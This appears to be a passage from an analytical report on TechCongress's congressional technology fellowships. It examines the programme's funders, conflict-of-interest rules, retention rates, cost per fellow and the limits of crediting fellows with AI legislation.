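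| 2026 | Hope Mango | House select committee on China (R) | AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and robotics |
| 2026 | Elizabeth Merrigan | Sen. Brian Schatz (D) | AI governance, with online safety and privacy |
| 2026 | Nate Owens | Sen. Eric Schmitt (R) | AI for national security |

Rounds and the China committee each took an AI fellow two years in a row. Of these fellows, Sandagata had used machine learning to analyse public opinion for political campaigns, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Keil is a Marine Corps veteran who has worked on AI strategy, and Mango is a former Army officer and weapons analyst, according to their profiles in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

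Some of the fellows' 2026 work is about Congress's own use of AI. Evan Straka, who works with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, covers AI and the future of work and is helping to develop AI tools for staff to research and track information.

Nickelson's account gives a better idea of the work than a portfolio, which shows only what an office asked a fellow to cover. Her account includes two bills. TechCongress credits her with "substantial contributions" to the TEST AI Act, on testing AI systems, and the LISTOS Act, on how online platforms serve people who use languages other than English. Luján had introduced a version of the TEST AI Act in 2023, before Nickelson arrived, so her work on that bill developed an existing idea. Neither she nor TechCongress reports that either bill passed.

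She also had to explain to colleagues why companies spend millions protecting what looks like "a bunch of numbers". The numbers are a model's weights, which are learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it. An aide who didn't know this could misjudge a bill on AI security.

Nickelson wrote that in meetings with lobbyists, she could ask technical questions that showed a company "was not actually trying to solve the problem". She did not name the company or the problem, so others can't check the story. But of these accounts, hers comes closest to describing the help Moore lacked before the CISPA vote.

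Some fellows have gone on to work on AI in the executive branch. Jason Liang covered AI for Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, in 2024, and Candace Moix worked on technology for Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. Both then joined the AI Safety Fellowship. TechCongress's 2025 roster lists six people in that programme, five at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and one at the Energy Department. At the centre, Liang works with companies that build AI systems to evaluate those systems for national security risks.

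## Judging the fellowships: who pays, who stays and what can be credited

An outside organisation that pays congressional staff might serve its donors rather than Congress, or spend heavily on people who leave after a year. To judge such a programme, a reader needs to know who funds it, what the donors get in return, how many fellows stay, and what would have happened without them. TechCongress has fairly good answers about its donors but much weaker evidence about its results.

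### Who pays for TechCongress

Moore started looking for money in January 2015 and expected to have it by spring, but it took him until November. According to *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by Siegel Family Endowment, a TechCongress donor, a crowdfunding campaign raised about $8,000 and led to a Washington Post profile, which helped Moore gain access to larger funders. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, named LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as the initial financier.

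Since then, TechCongress has relied mainly on large foundations. The main grants appear in the Knight Foundation's *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress* (2018) and *Communities*, the Ford Foundation's grant database, the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation*.

| Foundation | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
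| Knight Foundation | November 2018 | $1 million |
| Ford Foundation, through New America | August 2019, increased April 2020 | $1.05 million |
| Hewlett Foundation | October 2021 | $250,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | May 2022 | $200,000 |
| Knight Foundation | May 2022 | $2.5 million |
| Packard Foundation | 2023 | $450,000 |
| Ford Foundation | November 2023 | $615,000 |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $450,000 |

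Under the rules set out in its *About Us*, TechCongress takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, no funder provides more than 25 percent of its budget, and funders have no say in who becomes a fellow, how fellows train or where they work. Companies do give services. In *Our Team*, TechCongress thanks Quorum for letting fellows use its software for tracking legislation, and the law firm Wiley Rein for free legal advice.

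The 25 percent rule is hard to check. Impala's *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax data, puts the largest grant of 2024 above $1.3 million. That is at least 28 percent of that year's revenue and about 45 percent of that year's spending. The grant could still meet the rule if it was meant to last several years, but to show that, TechCongress would have to publish how much of its yearly budget comes from each donor.

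None of these grants came from an AI company or from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind the Horizon fellowships, but either could have given support indirectly. Cause IQ's *Techcongress Foundation* lists $622,825 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money for donors who can remain anonymous. Horizon also funds other fellowship programmes, so Open Philanthropy's money could reach TechCongress that way too.

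The most important gap is who funds the AI Safety Fellowship, because at least one of its fellows evaluates AI companies' systems. TechCongress named no funder when it announced the programme. At $190,000 each, stipends for its six known fellows would cost $1.14 million for a full year. In July, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that the Kapor Foundation was funding "fellowships within federal agencies", but did not name the fellowships. Kapor's package was worth nearly $1.5 million and included several other projects, so that money alone probably could not have covered the AI programme.

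The rules on fellows' own interests are clearer. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* treats an interest as a conflict if it could significantly impair a fellow's objectivity or give anyone an unfair competitive advantage. The interests it lists include board seats, consultancies, and past and future work, paid or unpaid. Fellows also had to follow the conduct rules for federal employees. But a fellow with no stake in an AI company could still receive a stipend from someone who has one, and the statement fellows signed would not reveal it.

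### Whether the money buys influence

Politico investigated two other fellowship programmes in late 2023. Its October article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, was about Horizon. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. One Horizon fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI.

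Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. She also feared that attention to future catastrophes would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other present harms. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

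Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and help smaller rivals. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. In a 2022 document that Politico had found, Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but added that they need not hold any particular worldview.

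Levine's reply addresses the financial motive better than it addresses Raji's worry about attention. A donor with nothing to gain financially can still change what Congress spends its time on by paying for specialists in one kind of risk, even if nobody tells those specialists what to write.

In December, Bordelon reported that AAAS, the science association, had placed six AI fellows in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the programme's funding. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner that July and then helped raise the money. Horizon added $150,000. Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the senators leading the AI Insight Forums, were among those who hosted the AAAS fellows, and both already had Horizon fellows.

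Stretton compared this to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. AAAS answered that the companies could not choose the fellows or their offices, and Mundie said that good policy requires talking to "the people who actually are doing the stuff". An aide to Ron Wyden, another host, said the senator set the direction of the office's technology work. These safeguards limit what a company can ask of a fellow, but a man with close ties to two of the donors had still helped decide that Congress would get AI fellows and when it would get them.

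Neither article identified a bill that a fellow had altered to suit a donor. Stretton's objection doesn't depend on finding one, since conflict-of-interest rules exist because such influence is hard to detect.

Neither article accused TechCongress of wrongdoing. The October article mentioned it only as another funder of fellows, cited by Levine and Zwetsloot in Horizon's defence. In December, Bordelon reported Hoffman's early money and Moore's statement that TechCongress had since given up corporate funding. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation made the harshest comments, but they were about two Congressional Black Caucus Foundation fellowships that carried Google's and Facebook's names. He called programmes like TechCongress and AAAS a "really valuable kind of stopgap". Kevin Kosar's complaint that fellows soon leave does apply to TechCongress, but it isn't an allegation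 of corruption.

Moore told Bordelon that TechCongress avoided fellowships on specific technologies, and that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was "a red flag". About six months later, TechCongress was advertising an AI-only fellowship. This was a one-time programme outside Congress, so it may have been a deliberate exception, but the fellowship weakens one of the distinctions Moore had drawn between TechCongress and its peers.

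InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *TechCongress Foundation*, questions the program's claim to be nonpartisan because Moore worked for a Democrat and had run training for Democratic staff, and because New America and the Ford Foundation, which helped launch TechCongress, lean left. The placement lists are better evidence, and they show fellows placed almost evenly with Democrats and Republicans.

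### How many fellows stay

By mid-2025, 30 of the 123 fellows TechCongress had placed in Congress (24 percent) had become full-time congressional staff. At the end of the year TechCongress announced five more, bringing the total to 35 out of more than 130 (about 27 percent). One of the five, Connor Sandagata, had covered AI for Rounds as a fellow and took a permanent job covering it for Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican.

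TechCongress describes all 35 as "serving as staffers", but it got that number by adding the new hires to the earlier total without subtracting anyone who had left, so the figure is better read as the number ever hired.

The rate has not improved since 2022. That year FedScoop reported, in a story that TechCongress reposted, that about 20 of the first 65 fellows (31 percent) had stayed. On these figures, about 15 of the next 65 (23 percent) did. The 2022 Knight grant was supposed to produce about 40 permanent jobs from about 120 placements, or a third.

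Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third are able to, and he blamed tight budgets. If that is right, most of those who leave would have stayed if there had been a job for them. TechCongress says that more than two-thirds remain in the public sector, many of them elsewhere in government.

None of these percentages measures how many people TechCongress brought into Congress who would not have come anyway. People who apply for a year on Capitol Hill are already unusually interested in government, and TechCongress picks the most promising of them. The natural comparison is with finalists who narrowly missed a place. If 5 percent of those finalists found congressional jobs by another route, the fellowship would deserve credit for about 22 of its 27 percentage points, but only about 7 if 20 percent did. TechCongress knows who its finalists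 were and could find out where they went, although it would need several years of data because each class is so small.

TechCongress's tax filings suggest that it spent roughly $150,000 to $175,000 per fellow, including overheads. ProPublica's *Techcongress Foundation* shows spending of $7.7 million from 2022 to 2024, and TechCongress's published totals imply that it placed about 44 fellows between mid-2022 and the end of 2024. The lower figure applies if half of the 2022 spending belongs to that period, and the higher figure applies if all of it does. Both are slightly too high for the congressional programme because the 2024 spending also covers the start of the AI Safety Fellowship.

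A fellow costs more than the median House legislative director's salary in 2024, though that salary excludes benefits and recruitment. Because one fellow in four stays, each permanent hire costs donors about $600,000 to $700,000. That would be poor value if permanent hires were the only aim, but the offices also get a year's work from every fellow.

Moore thinks the longer stays matter most. He told the Siegel Family Endowment that a fellow's output triples every year, so a fourth-year staffer produces 27 times as much as a first-year fellow. He gave no measurements, and the figure is better read as an illustration of how hard Congress is to learn. He estimated that Congress needed about 60 technologists on staff to have one present whenever it discussed policy, and hoped to reach that number by 2026. Congress had just under 30 in autumn 2023, and TechCongress does not appear to have published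 a newer count.

Under the stricter test in the Hewlett Foundation's *For Organizational Planning*, TechCongress succeeds when Congress is "solving its own tech deficit" and no longer needs the organisation. By that standard, a larger class of fellows is not in itself progress. TechCongress had $6.2 million in net assets at the end of 2024, enough for about two years at that year's rate of spending. By 2025 it was recruiting in new fields.

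### What a fellow can take credit for

TechCongress says its fellows supported AI bills including the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who is now Senate majority leader, worked on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would have made companies assess the effects of their AI systems and self-certify the safety of riskier ones. Bordelon confirmed that Thune had a TechCongress fellow working on AI policy.

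This shows that a fellow was in the relevant office at the time, but Thune might have introduced the same bill without one. A senator who plans to legislate on AI has more reason than others to ask for an AI fellow, so fellows will tend to work in offices that introduce AI bills even if they don't change what the bills say. Permanent aides, lobbyists and other programmes' fellows may also work on the same text.

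TechCongress's wording also makes it harder to judge what fellows contributed. Its *Our Impact* credits them with "issuing" the House modernization committee's recommendations and "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour. Only the committee could issue its recommendations, and a law needs majorities in both chambers and usually a president's signature.

Moore has made broader claims. He told the Siegel Family Endowment that the hearings with a Facebook whistleblower in 2021 and with Altman in 2023 were much more thoughtful than the one with Mark Zuckerberg in 2018. He also pointed out that the Senate Judiciary Committee had held four technology hearings in the two years before Zuckerberg's, but eleven in less than half of the Congress that began in 2023. He attributed Congress's interest in AI rules to the technologists on its staff.

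The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which soon put AI in the news every day, is a simpler explanation for much of that interest. The hearings also differed in ways unrelated to staff, since a whistleblower wants to answer questions and a chief executive under investigation may not. TechCongress also already had fellows in Congress in 2018, when at least one prepared a member for Zuckerberg's testimony.

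That fellow spoke to David Shorr, a consultant who evaluated the programme for TechCongress. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior aides who supervised them. The supervisors' accounts are the best evidence available because supervisors could compare a fellow with other staff. One said their fellow "just made us so much faster". Moore had modelled his programme on a health policy fellowship, and another supervisor preferred TechCongress fellows to some of the health policy fellows, who "tend to want to watch". Fellows and supervisors both said that technologists were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists, where they could tell when a lobbyist's claims were wrong. This agrees with Anna Nickelson's account of such meetings in 2025.

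Shorr also found that seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies and only two on bills, so a list of laws is a poor measure of what fellows do. Some of their work leaves no public record. One fellow, for example, called other offices to talk them out of technology proposals the fellow thought were misguided, and sometimes succeeded.

One of the most experienced fellows doubted that technical knowledge was the main reason for their success, and told Shorr it came from being "an activist more than a technologist". If the same is true of many fellows, an office might get similar results from a good advocate with no engineering background.

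Shorr wrote that the evaluation "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness", and put suggestions for improving the organisation in a separate, confidential report. The evaluation also predates nearly all of the fellows' AI work.

Evaluators could get stronger evidence by asking supervisors what they would have done without the fellow, and by comparing drafts of a bill or letter from before and after the fellow worked on it. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the offices would have to agree to share those drafts. Since fellows get more offers than they can accept, an outside evaluator could also compare the offices they joined with the ones they turned down, counting the oversight letters each office sent, the amendments it won and the technologists it later hired. But fellows may choose offices that were already more active on technology.
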